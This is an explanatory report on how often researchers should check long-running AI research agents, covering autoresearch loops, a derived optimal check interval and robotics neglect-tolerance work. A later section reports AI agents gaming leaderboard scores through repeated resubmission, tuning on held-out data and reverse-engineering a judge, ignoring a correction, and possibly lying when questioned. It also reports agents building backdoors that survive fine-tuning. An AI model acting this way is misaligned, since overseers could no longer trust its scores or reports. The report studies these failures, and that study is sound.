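# How often to check on AI research agents: close steering compared with long unsupervised runs

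## What it means to steer a research agent or to let it run

A research agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to plan, write code, run experiments and report results. In machine-learning research, the tools are typically a code editor, a command line and access to graphics processors (GPUs) for training models, sometimes with a way to search the literature. The software that gives the model these tools, along with memory, instructions and a work loop, is called the harness. Large AI companies now use such agents routinely. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher there was using coding agents daily by mid-August 2026.

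Anyone who hands work to an agent has to decide how often to check it. A check is one occasion on which a person looks at the agent's work and may change its course. Many checks change nothing, but a check counts as an intervention if the person changes the goal, the method, the budget or a fact. The check interval is the time the agent spends working between two checks. Under close steering, the person and the agent work in short exchanges, and the person reads and redirects every few minutes. In an unsupervised run, the agent works for anywhere from an hour to days without anyone looking at its work or redirecting it. Other arrangements have check intervals between these two.

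### One experiment, supervised two ways

Most research agents repeat the same cycle of proposing a change, writing the code, running the experiment, reading the result and deciding what to keep. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes this cycle line by line for an agent that spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. The agent reads its research log, proposes a single change and writes down the reason for it. It edits the code, confirms that the new network stays within the limits on size and compute, enters the plan in the log, submits one training job and stops. When the job ends, the harness returns control to the agent, which reads the score, logs the result with a short interpretation and compares it with the best version so far. The agent makes the new version the baseline if it is better,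 reverts the change if not, and then starts the cycle again.

An invented example shows how supervision affects this loop. A researcher wants an agent to improve how well a program handles misspellings when it sorts customer messages by topic. No collection of real misspelled messages exists, so the agent has to make the misspellings itself. Each training run takes ten minutes.

Suppose the researcher stays and checks on the agent every ten minutes. At the first check, the researcher sees that the agent creates misspellings by swapping letters at random. Real customers hit neighbouring keys and drop double letters, so the researcher explains this and the agent rewrites that part. At the third check, the agent proposes a model four times larger, and the researcher refuses because the program has to run on a phone. After an hour, the researcher has checked six times and intervened twice. The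 work is close to what the researcher had in mind, but the researcher has done almost nothing else.

An unsupervised run depends heavily on what the researcher foresees. Suppose the researcher writes a brief at 6 p.m., goes home and reads the result at 9 a.m. The log lists about ninety runs, and accuracy has risen from 81% to 94%. But the agent used the same random-letter script to create misspellings for both training and testing, so most of the gain comes from learning to undo that script, and the best model is too large for a phone. If the brief had covered both points, the agent would have completed ninety useful runs that night for perhaps twenty minutes of human work.

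### Autoresearch

The simplest real example of an unsupervised run is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public code repository with a working set-up for training a small language model on one GPU. Karpathy was a founding employee of OpenAI, later led AI at Tesla and now works independently. The repository has three important files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and neither the person nor the agent changes it. The second is the training script, where the agent may alter anything, including the model's architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) and the batch size. The third, program.md, is a page of instructions in ordinary English, which the person edits.

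During a run, the agent changes the training script, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better, and the measure does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so very different designs remain comparable. The agent keeps the change if the number has improved, discards it otherwise, and then tries another. Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour and about a hundred during a night's sleep. A run from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. would allow at most 180.

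The loop runs without waiting for a person. The instructions, as quoted in Verdent's guide to the project, tell the agent "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", because the human might be asleep. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses a similar loop to search for prediction models that are easier to interpret, gives its agent nearly the same instruction.

Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports on a two-day run of 700 experiments, 20 of which yielded improvements. Together, the 20 changes cut a somewhat larger model's training time by 11%. About 97% of the experiments brought no improvement, but this mattered little because each took five minutes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the pattern's success to a single unambiguous score and a tight time limit, which keeps any one failure from wasting much time. Karpathy claims more broadly that agents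 can do this for any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

Some critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML, the automated tuning of models that Google, Microsoft and others have practised for years. Karpathy answered that older methods were far weaker, since here a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. The agent's proposals are more inventive than those in classical tuning, but the rule for accepting them is just as simple. Safdar and Saadeldin note that keep-or-discard amounts to greedy hill-climbing. The agent keeps only changes that improve the result, so it never accepts a temporary loss on the way to a better design. The five-minute limit also biases the search against changes that help only in longer training.

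According to *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026), fixed experiment cycles and similar structures in the harness can make agents more reliable, but they also make it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the harness and how much from the model.

### The costs on each side

Long intervals between checks risk drift from intent, a growing gap between what the agent is pursuing and what the researcher wanted. The overnight misspelling run is an example. Drift often enters through a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for the result the researcher wants. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a case from Meta, where agents improve the model that ranks search suggestions. The first version of the system optimised a score for predicting clicks. That score gave too much credit for trivially predictable cases, in which users were navigating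 directly to something, and gains on it did not reliably carry over to real use. The agent had followed its instructions, but people had chosen the wrong score and had to diagnose the problem themselves.

Wasted compute is a separate problem, because an agent can pursue the right goal with a method that has no chance of working. The same early system tried eight times to improve the ranking model by tuning the optimiser, and failed each time, before the engineers pointed it towards changes in architecture. Early experiments took six to ten hours each, so the eight attempts used roughly two to three days on a 64-GPU installation. The first few failures were informative, but an engineer reading the log would probably have stopped the agent by the eighth.

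The useful measure here is the derailment rate, which is how often, per hour of agent work, a mistake makes the work after it useless until someone or something corrects it. An agent that derails once in twenty hours has a rate of 0.05 per hour.

Frequent checks take up the researcher's time. Ninety checks in fifteen hours, at two minutes each, add up to three hours of reading, and the researcher also has to refocus on other work ninety times. Frequent checks can also waste the agent's time. If an agent on a five-minute cycle stops at 6:20 p.m. to ask a question and gets the answer at 9 a.m., the GPU sits idle for 14 hours and 40 minutes, long enough for 176 experiments. This idle time depends partly on how the work is set up, because it occurs only where the agent has to wait for the person.

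How these costs balance depends on how good the agent is, and two measures of that recur in the literature. The unaided success rate is the share of delegated tasks that an agent completes with no intervention. An agent that completes 13 tasks out of 20 this way has a rate of 65%. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that the time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and that the model's own running time may be quite different. The horizon is not a measure of how long one can safely leave the agent alone, though it is easy to misread it that way.

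### Approving, redirecting and reviewing

"Human oversight" of an agent can mean approving individual actions, redirecting the work or reviewing the finished result. A person can do any of these without the others, though people often discuss them as one thing.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user to approve each action, such as a change to a file. Approval guards against harmful steps like deleting data, but it does little to prevent pointless research, since a person can approve two hundred sensible commands in a row for an experiment that was never worth running. Karpathy tells users to disable all permissions before they start. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often, which suggests that they are watching the direction of the work instead. This report counts clicking "approve" as a check only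 if the person is also reading where the work is going.

Redirecting changes what the agent does next. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes a harness for computational materials science, sorts human interventions by what they supply. A person may set the question and its limits at the start, add missing scientific information, refine or redefine the goal, require or forbid a method, settle a conflict that the system cannot resolve, or stop the project. A person can redirect an agent without pausing it. At Meta, Li and colleagues steered by editing files that the agent read at the start of every cycle, including a list of ideas to try and a list of what had not worked. The experiments kept running, and each edit took effect on the next cycle.

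Review at the end of a run lets people consider factors that the score left out. The Meta engineers read through the accumulated changes for coherence and then tested the final model on live users. Search volume rose by 0.23%, but the page also took longer to appear, a delay that the agent's objective did not include. By the time of the review, the campaign had lasted 31 days and used about 360,000 GPU-hours. If the main idea had been wrong, engineers relying on review alone would have found out only after the money was spent.

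### Where people disagree

Karpathy has supported both close steering and long unsupervised runs. In a 2025 talk that Latent Space recapped, he advised keeping AI on a "tight leash" and making the cycle of generating and verifying as fast as possible. Kahn reports that by March 2026 Karpathy expected every frontier laboratory to run swarms of agents, with humans "(optionally)" contributing at the edges. The two views are compatible if they apply to different kinds of work. The talk was about products whose output a person has to verify, whereas in autoresearch a script verifies the output.

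*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda posted on the forum LessWrong, says that people must remain able to guide the path of research as well as judge its output. It separates "destination-focused" research, which has a defined end state, from "direction-focused" research, in which someone follows a promising lead without knowing where it goes. Autoresearch is destination-focused, and the agenda accepts that such work allows a test of whether the agent has reached the end state. Exploratory work has no fixed signal to show that it has gone off course. One unnoticed error can invalidate everything that branches from it, and the deeper the branch, the harder the error is to trace. The author adds that researchers already fail to notice when even a handful of agents game their goals.

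A commenter on the post objected that agents with good taste and faithful reporting would need no special machinery for guidance, and that leaving the original goal for something more important can be the whole point of research. The agenda's counterargument is that nobody would hire a human scientist and then give no guidance for months or years. The analogy is fair, but it supports occasional checks much better than constant ones. The remaining dispute is over how a researcher would know that an agent's judgment is good, since most of the evidence comes from having checked its work.

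OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working "under human supervision" by March 2028. It says it has already reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Humans there still choose what to work on, pick out the findings worth following up, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. This division of labour doesn't determine how often humans should check on the agents, though the company acknowledges that agents still need considerable steering on harder tasks.

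Other designs fall between these two approaches. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) argues that full automation lowers quality where expert judgment matters, while approving every step cancels the gain in efficiency. It therefore concentrates human attention on a few decisions, such as the choice of hypothesis and the design of the experiment. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which a separate agent decides after each cycle whether to continue or pause for a person. Reasons to pause include an ambiguous question or incompatible next steps. This spares the researcher routine checks, but it works only when the system recognises that something is unclear, so it can miss cases where an agent has confidently misread the brief.

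## What theory says about the best interval between checks

Frequent checks take up the researcher's time, and infrequent ones risk wasting agent hours. Computer engineers faced the same trade-off in the 1970s with long calculations that could crash, and they solved it with a short formula. Applying that formula to research agents is this report's own idea, and neither the application nor the dollar figures below are established results.

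### Deriving the interval

The derailment rate, λ, is the number of derailments per hour of agent work. The relative cost of a check, k, is the cost of one check divided by the cost of running the agent for an hour. If a check costs $30 and the agent costs $60 an hour to run, k is 0.5.

Checks cost k every τ hours, or k/τ per hour. For the derailments, suppose that the interval is short compared with the average time between them. The chance of a derailment in one interval is then about λτ. It can happen at any moment with equal probability, so on average it happens halfway through and ruins the remaining τ/2 hours. The expected loss is λτ × τ/2 per interval, or λτ/2 per hour. Adding the two costs gives:

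loss per hour ≈ k/τ + λτ/2

A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −k/τ² + λ/2, equals zero, so:

best τ = √(2k/λ)

The two terms are equal at this interval, so researchers can judge their own interval without knowing λ. If checks over the past month took far more time than was lost to derailments, the interval was too short. The interval need not be exact, since one twice or half the best length raises the loss by only 25%, and an estimate of λ would have to be wrong by a factor of four to put the interval that far off.

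Reading time tends to grow with the interval, since a longer run leaves a longer log. Any part of it that grows in proportion to the interval adds the same reading time per hour of run, so it doesn't change which interval is best. Only the fixed part of a check, such as reopening the project and remembering what the agent was trying to do, matters for k.

### The origin in crash recovery

A long computation can save its state periodically and restart from the last save after a crash. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) approximates the best time between saves as the square root of (2 × save time × mean time between failures). Young complained that operators were using rules of thumb "with no substantial justification". For an IBM machine that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, the best interval was 21 minutes.

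Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, allowed for several failures in one segment and for failures during a restart. If M is the mean time between failures and δ is the save time, the best interval τ satisfies (1 − τ/M)e^((τ+δ)/M) = 1. Daly also showed that using Young's simpler rule instead adds at most about 4.4% to the total running time, as long as a save takes less than roughly half of M.

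A crash differs from a derailment in what it destroys. It wipes out the work since the last save, whereas a derailment spares the earlier work and ruins what follows. Each destroys half an interval on average, which is why the same formula fits both. They part ways when intervals are long. If the researcher keeps everything the agent did before the mistake, an interval yields (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ useful hours on average and costs as much as τ + k hours of running. The ratio of the two is highest when

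e^x − 1 − x = λk, with x = λτ.

When x is small, the left side is approximately x²/2, which gives the square-root formula again. At the exact optimum, the share of all spending that goes to useful work is e^(−x).

The other difference is that Young assumed an operator would notice a crash at once. An agent that has derailed keeps running and writing confident log entries, which is closer to a silent error, a corrupted value that nobody notices until someone verifies the data. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) models computations that find such errors only through verification. If the computation saves only once per verification, any error forces it to redo the whole segment. The same applies to a researcher who can see that a run went wrong but not where. Each derailment then wastes τ hours instead of τ/2, so the best interval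 falls from √(2k/λ) to about √(k/λ), some 30% shorter.

It is therefore worth saving work far more often than checking it. An agent can do this with almost no extra effort by committing its code after every experiment, and the researcher can later search back through the commits for the last sound version. Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search, which tests the middle save first and then halves the remaining range each time. Software can also do part of the search. In the system described in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a language model picks a range of saved states around the decision that led to the failure, and a second step chooses one state from that range, excluding those already known to lead to dead ends.

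Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a rule of the same kind for chains of language model calls and tested it directly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They fixed their forecasts using development data, and the forecasts were correct about the cheapest interval on new data at every price of verification they tested. A program checked each segment, so the result supports the arithmetic but doesn't show how well people would do as checkers.

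### A worked example

Suppose an agent derails once every eight hours on average, so λ = 1/8 per hour. Each check takes 15 minutes of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, so it costs $37.50. The cost of running the agent depends mostly on its hardware, and might be $600 an hour on a large cluster or $6 an hour on a single GPU.

| Cost of running the agent, per hour | k (hours) | Best interval, simple formula | Best interval, exact | Share of spending that buys useful work | Cost of a useful hour |
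|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 0.0625 | 1.0 h | 1.0 h | 88% | $678 |
| $75 | 0.5 | 2.8 h | 2.7 h | 72% | $105 |
| $6 | 6.25 | 10 h | 8.3 h | 36% | $17 |

The agent and the researcher are the same in every row, yet the best interval ranges from one hour to a full working day, so reliability alone isn't enough to determine how often to check. In the last row, nearly two-thirds of the money goes to checks and ruined work, but that interval is still the right choice because the researcher's time is the expensive part.

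Leaving the agent alone for 15 hours overnight would raise the cost of a useful hour from $105 to $172 at the middle price, but only from $17 to $19 at $6 an hour. Someone with a single GPU therefore loses little by leaving the agent unchecked overnight.

The best interval lengthens slowly as agents improve, because the derailment rate λ sits under a square root. If λ falls to a quarter, from one derailment in 8 hours to one in 32, the best interval at $75 an hour only about doubles, from 2.7 to 5.5 hours. An interval ten times as long would need an agent that derails roughly a hundred times less often.

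### Checks that miss the mistake

So far every check has caught every derailment. Suppose instead that a check spots a derailment with probability d, and that each later check has the same chance of catching one that earlier checks missed. It then takes 1/d checks on average to find it. The agent wastes half an interval before the first check and a full interval for each check that fails, which comes to τ(1/d − 1/2) hours. Putting this in place of τ/2 gives:

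best τ = √(k/(λ(1/d − 1/2)))

When d = 1, this is the same as the earlier formula. When d = 0.5, the best interval is shorter by a factor of √3, about 1.7, and the total loss is higher by the same factor. At $75 an hour, the best interval drops from 2.8 hours to 1.6 hours.

The formula also shows when a quick glance is better than a careful review. The loss depends on k(1/d − 1/2), so a two-minute glance does better than a flawless 15-minute review if it catches more than about 24% of derailments. If the researcher also needs ten minutes after every check to get back into other work, the glance has to catch more than about 65%. The case for frequent light checks therefore depends heavily on how much time each interruption takes up, which a later section discusses.

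The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. A researcher who doesn't know that real typing errors cluster on neighbouring keys will approve the random-letter script as readily at the tenth check as at the first. More checks by the same person won't catch such an error, but a second reader or a different kind of test might.

### What the formula leaves out

Delay is the easiest omission to fix. If the agent has to wait for the researcher while hardware charges continue, the idle hours should be added to k. In the $75 case, a two-hour wait at each check raises k from 0.5 to 2.5 and the best interval from 2.7 hours to 5.6. Letting the agent keep working while the researcher reads would usually be cheaper.

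A mistake can also take time to become visible. Contaminated training data, for example, may look fine until the final evaluation. Aupy and colleagues proved that such a delay doesn't change the best interval for saving, because the computation loses that time once per error however often it saves. Their proof requires that all old saves survive. When they kept only three saves and assumed that saving took little time, the interval that minimised waste left a 50% risk that all three were corrupt. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, found that when errors take very long to detect, the best interval is at least as long as the delay. For a research agent, these results suggest keeping every version and timing checks for when mistakes would be visible.

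The formula leaves out harm outside the run. It counts only the hours a mistake wastes, but an agent that deletes a shared dataset or emails a wrong result to a collaborator can do far more damage. Restricting what the agent may do protects against such harm better than checking more often.

The square-root rule also holds for drift that builds gradually. If the value lost per hour grows in proportion to the time since the last check, the average loss is still proportional to τ, and only the constant changes. But a small departure from what the researcher wanted is harder to detect than a broken script, so d is lowest when the drift would be easiest to correct.

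*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for the time people spend fixing errors. In interviews and trials with eight users of AI agents, people repeatedly confirmed the result, diagnosed the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo the work. The paper's model assigns a time to each stage and schedules checks to minimize the expected total. A fixed diagnosis time per error wouldn't change the best interval. But participants tended to read the history from the beginning, so diagnosis takes longer after a longer run, which is a reason to check somewhat sooner. In a test with 48 people on everyday multi-step tasks, the schedule cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end.

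Equally spaced checks are the best policy when failures happen at random and without warning, but agents often give warning. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), a large model checks the work of a smaller one, either every three, five or seven steps or when a learned trigger fires. Even the best fixed schedule cost substantially more per task than the trigger on both benchmarks, and it was also notably less accurate on the web-task benchmark. A researcher could copy this by asking for an alert when a run crashes twice in a row or a score jumps implausibly, and keeping the fixed interval as a backstop.

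### Whether agents have a half-life

The formula treats λ as constant, so an agent is as likely to derail in its tenth hour as in its first. The best-known argument for a constant rate is in the philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which reanalysed the research organisation METR's results on 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning. Ord found that a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task fit the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer.

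Under this model, an agent has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time completes a two-day task a quarter of the time. The task length that an agent completes with probability p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times its half-life, or about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Ord explains this by saying that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, that failing any of them can fail the whole task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from their own mistakes.

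The derailment rate λ equals ln 2 divided by the half-life. In the worked example, λ is 1/8, so the half-life is 5.5 hours of agent running time. METR's horizons count human time, so if the agent works four times as fast as a person, this half-life corresponds to a horizon of about 22 hours. The conversion is rough because METR scores the finished task, which hides mistakes the agent made and repaired, and because some failures come from tasks the agent could never have done.

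The constant-rate model already fit the data imperfectly in 2025. It predicts an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the ratio at four to six. Human success also fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

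In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and argued in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. He credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with an extra "shape" parameter. A shape of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means a falling one. Hamilton found a shape of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With a shape of 0.6, the first tenth of a run would carry a quarter of its total risk, so checks should cluster near the start. Ord also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well disagree by a factor of 20 on the 99% horizon, which makes such extrapolated figures a poor basis for planning long unsupervised runs.

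Ord had raised a problem with the new conclusion in a footnote to the first essay. If half of all tasks are risky and half are easy, each with a constant failure rate, the agent soon fails most of the risky ones. The tasks still running after a few hours are then mostly easy, so the average failure rate falls even though no single task has become safer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that horizon curves cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Curves of the kind Hamilton fitted are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises during each task.

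In one experiment, Zhao ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on 100 arithmetic chains, eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48. The first 24 steps were identical, but the model got them all right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long ones. A second model showed a gap of 31.5 percentage points between chains of 48 and 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the effect on the first model and about half on the second. The failure rate also rose within the long runs. The share of 48-step chains completed was about 50 percentage points below what a constant or falling rate would allow.

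The experiment tested small models on arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about large models doing research. Still, it is evidence against the idea that an agent needs less checking the longer it has been running, and it suggests that a task can be riskier from its first step simply because it is long. A constant λ remains a reasonable starting point if the researcher estimates it from their own logs of similar work. Four derailments in 32 hours of running would be enough for a first estimate, because the square root in the formula reduces the effect of errors in λ on the interval.

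### Neglect tolerance

Robotics researchers approached the problem by studying human attention. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gave a procedure for deciding how long the supervisor of an automatic process should wait between checks. When Sheridan and Rouse compared people with the optimal strategy in a prediction task, people tended to avoid long intervals even where the strategy called for them. This was a laboratory task with a random signal, but it suggests that the tendency to check too often predates AI agents.

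Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced the term neglect tolerance for how well a robot keeps working while its operator ignores it. They plot the robot's effectiveness against the time since it last had attention. The neglect time is how long effectiveness takes to fall to the lowest acceptable level. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, paired neglect time with interaction time, the average time a person needs to bring the robot back to peak performance. The number of robots one person can manage, called the fan-out, is at most the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus one.

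Crandall and colleagues measured these curves with 40 students who steered simulated robots through mazes while other tasks called them away. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with a list of waypoints still worked at about 40% of capacity. Robots under joystick control, or with instructions only for the next junction, had dropped to zero or close to it. But in a smaller trial with a real robot in a condemned building, performance under junction-by-junction control peaked higher than with the waypoint list and then decayed much faster, so close steering can get more out of a machine while the operator is paying attention to it.

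The best interval can be used as the neglect time to estimate fan-out, the number of agents one researcher can supervise. At $75 an hour, with 2.7 hours between 15-minute checks, one researcher could supervise at most 11 agents. At $600 an hour, the maximum is four. Real limits will be lower, because Crandall and colleagues found that performance keeps falling while the operator works out what the robot has been doing, and Olsen and Goodrich expected the effort per robot to grow with the number of robots.

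Several warnings from the work on robots also apply to AI agents. A robot can approach its target at full speed while driving into a dead end, just as an agent can raise a proxy metric with a worthless approach. Neglect time measured from people's behaviour also depends on trust, because an operator who doubts the robot steps in earlier. A designer can also lengthen neglect time without any benefit, for example by slowing the robot down or requiring instructions that take longer to write than the supervision they save. A researcher who spends a day perfecting the brief for a one-day run makes the same mistake.

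It is sometimes better to wait before stepping in. Work on robot swarms, including *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, has found that an operator who waits before redirecting a swarm can get it to the new goal sooner. Waiting may also help when an agent is halfway through a training run, if the result would show whether the agent needs redirecting.

### When another attempt can replace a check

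Sometimes the cheapest response to a derailment is to discard the run and start again. If the derailment rate λ is constant, a run of L hours avoids derailment with probability e^(−λL), so it takes e^(λL) attempts on average to get a clean one. If an automatic test can identify clean runs for free and without error, each useful hour costs e^(λL) times the hourly price of running the agent. Under the best schedule of checks, with an interval of τ hours, it costs e^(λτ) times that price. Rerunning is therefore cheaper whenever the whole task is shorter than τ.

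If the agent that derails once in eight hours has to start over after each failure, an eight-hour task takes 2.7 attempts on average. When the agent costs $6 an hour, rerunning costs about $130 and checking costs $135, so the two are nearly even. At $75 an hour, rerunning costs $1,631 and checking costs $838, because checks preserve the good work done before each mistake. Discarding and retrying is clearly better for Karpathy's experiments, which take five minutes each and are scored by a script.

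Most of the advantage comes from the automatic test. If a person has to spend 15 minutes judging each attempt, the cost of the eight-hour task at $6 an hour rises from $130 to $232. A test that wrongly accepts bad runs is a worse problem. If it accepts one bad run in ten, about 15% of accepted results are bad when 37% of runs are good, and nearly half are bad when only 10% are good. Retrying until a run passes gives bad runs more chances to be accepted, and harder tasks need more retries.

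Running several attempts at once saves elapsed time. If each has a 37% chance of success, five independent attempts will include at least one success 90% of the time. But attempts at the same task are far from independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which 83% of the sets either all succeeded or all failed, when independence would predict about 60%. Five agents that read the same ambiguous brief may well misread it in the same way. Someone then needs to correct the brief, because rerunning only helps when the failures were due to bad luck.

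Running several attempts also requires a way to choose among them. The crudest method is to run three copies and take a majority vote. Aupy and colleagues point out that this wastes at least two-thirds of the computing. Most of their schemes that combine saving with verification wasted less. Voting also needs more samples at each step as chains of dependent steps get longer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues showed that without any feedback on correctness, this number grows with the logarithm of the chain's length. A perfect check at each step removes that growth.

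*VeriHarness* (2026) uses the same model to produce attempts and to verify them, giving the verifier its own workspace and tools for gathering evidence. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in both roles, selecting and revising the output beat a single run on all five benchmarks tested, by 6.7 points on one and 8.9 on another. The verifier had no reference answers, as is usual in research, but it did have the task description. If that description leaves out something the researcher needs, such as a model small enough for a phone, the verifier is no more likely to notice than the agents were.

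## What logs of unattended runs show about drift and wasted compute

The formula for the best check interval assumes that a person who notices a derailment can fix it. Logs of real unsupervised runs give some reason to doubt this. They also show a lot of waste that involved no coding error, and at least one case where the score rose steadily while some of the agents had stopped doing research.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

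Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, records its own unattended runs to find out what goes wrong when AI agents do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Its August 2026 post, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes three tasks. In each run, four to six Claude agents, called workers, get a task and a description of the metric that will score them. They submit findings as pull requests, which are sets of code changes, each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scores every submission on held-out data and posts the score on a leaderboard, and workers can read each other's submissions. A run typically lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions.

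That is too much for most people to read, so the team questions workers partway through. It copies a worker's conversation and asks the copy what it is working on, while the original carries on. A second model compares the worker's stated goal and actual behaviour with what the researcher wanted. It gives a score from 0, for a worker that optimises only for the measurement, to 100, for one that pursues the intended outcome. The team can also question workers this way after a run has ended.

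In the first run, the workers had to teach a model bundles of linked concepts, such as the colour red, the animal dog and the shape triangle, so that it could supply the rest when shown only some. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher reported that every worker had stayed focused. But the team found three exceptions by looking at drops in the goal score. One worker had stopped its own run to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public practice metric as "uninformative" and started tuning directly against the held-out one. A third had decided that the held-out metric was "noise-dominated" and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping that one would score well by chance.

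The team calls this last trick lottery-farming. Resubmitting an unchanged solution works because a leaderboard keeps the best result. If the solution's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical submissions will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Once workers start resubmitting, a rising top score is weak evidence of progress. Here the cheating was minor and did not spoil the run. The team is more concerned that a researcher who already believes a run went well will probably ask an AI to search the logs for what the researcher expects to find.

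The second run was the most successful, apparently because its metric stopped being useful. The workers had to plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden response to some trigger, and make it survive later fine-tuning without damaging the model's general abilities. They reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they could no longer climb the leaderboard, the workers independently built harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to plant backdoors that random fine-tuning does not remove. A repeat with one fewer worker had a similar result. Arcadia's interpretation is that the workers were free to pursue the task's intended goal once they could no longer raise their scores. That is plausible, but it rests on two runs of a single task.

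Even this run was hard to supervise, because the workers' language drifted until outsiders could barely follow it. One late submission contained the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2". The earlier formula could omit reading time that grows in proportion to the log. But if each page also becomes harder to understand, reading time grows faster than the log, which favours shorter intervals between checks.

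### A correction that failed

The third task was the most open-ended, and the team expected little from it. The workers had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety are spreading to the researchers who talk to it. A language model judged the post. After about 150 submissions, little had changed except the wording and the order of sentences. The workers had reverse-engineered the judge almost immediately and concluded that its scores were noisy. All of them ended up resubmitting the same text in a loop to get a new high score.

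The researchers noticed and asked the workers to do good science. But the original prompt had told the workers to maximise the score, and the workers prioritised that instruction when the two conflicted.

Checking this run every ten minutes would have exposed the loop early but probably changed little, as long as the first instruction and the leaderboard stayed in place. A message sent halfway through a run doesn't remove the agent's earlier instructions, which can still outweigh it. Stopping the run, rewriting the prompt and starting again would likely have been better. At Meta, by contrast, the engineers put corrections in the agent's own files, where they became part of the standing instructions.

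The team repeated the task with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of Claude Fable 5, for 16 hours instead of six, and did not intervene. The workers again farmed the leaderboard score. The researcher dismissed the whole run, but the questioning revealed periods of real work. After restarting with an empty context, one worker stopped resubmitting rivals' entries and began gathering data from the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to chasing the score. The episode suggests that both the accumulated context and the competition were distracting the workers from the task.

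The team concedes that it may have encouraged some of this by fixing the post's conclusion in advance, which may have implied that misrepresenting results was acceptable. Still, the researchers' overall impressions were too favourable in the first run and too harsh in this one, so even the person who sets a task can miss a good deal when reviewing the results.

### Whether to believe the agent

Arcadia's team found that asking workers direct questions was surprisingly effective, but warns that a worker can lie. One reader of the post objected that such answers are the weakest evidence a long run provides, because the model shapes them for whoever is asking. The reader wanted to know whether any worker had given reassuring answers while it was already farming. Since the submissions record what each worker did, comparing them with its answers would be the obvious way to test the method.

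The same reader noted that one of the questions, whether the worker would behave differently without competition, is a strong hint. The team questions a copy of the worker, so the hint cannot change the run, but it can distort the score. In the first run, low scores led the team to find real misconduct. A low score is therefore a good reason to read the log, but a high score is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

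Another reader tried to prevent farming with a better brief. In this personal project, modelled on autoresearch, Claude Fable wrote an algorithm for redrawing images as polygons and had to make 20 submissions. The brief said that the true goal was performance on a hidden test set and that the visible score was only a proxy, but the last 13 submissions were still the same algorithm with different random seeds. Someone checking the run after the tenth submission could have saved the remaining ten.

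### Older and newer models

How often agents fail, and in what way, depends on the model. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests agents on five tasks built from well-regarded 2025 machine-learning papers. Each task includes the paper's data, scoring scripts and baseline methods but not the paper's own method, and the agent has to invent one that beats the strongest baseline. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the baseline in 1 of 15 attempts, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

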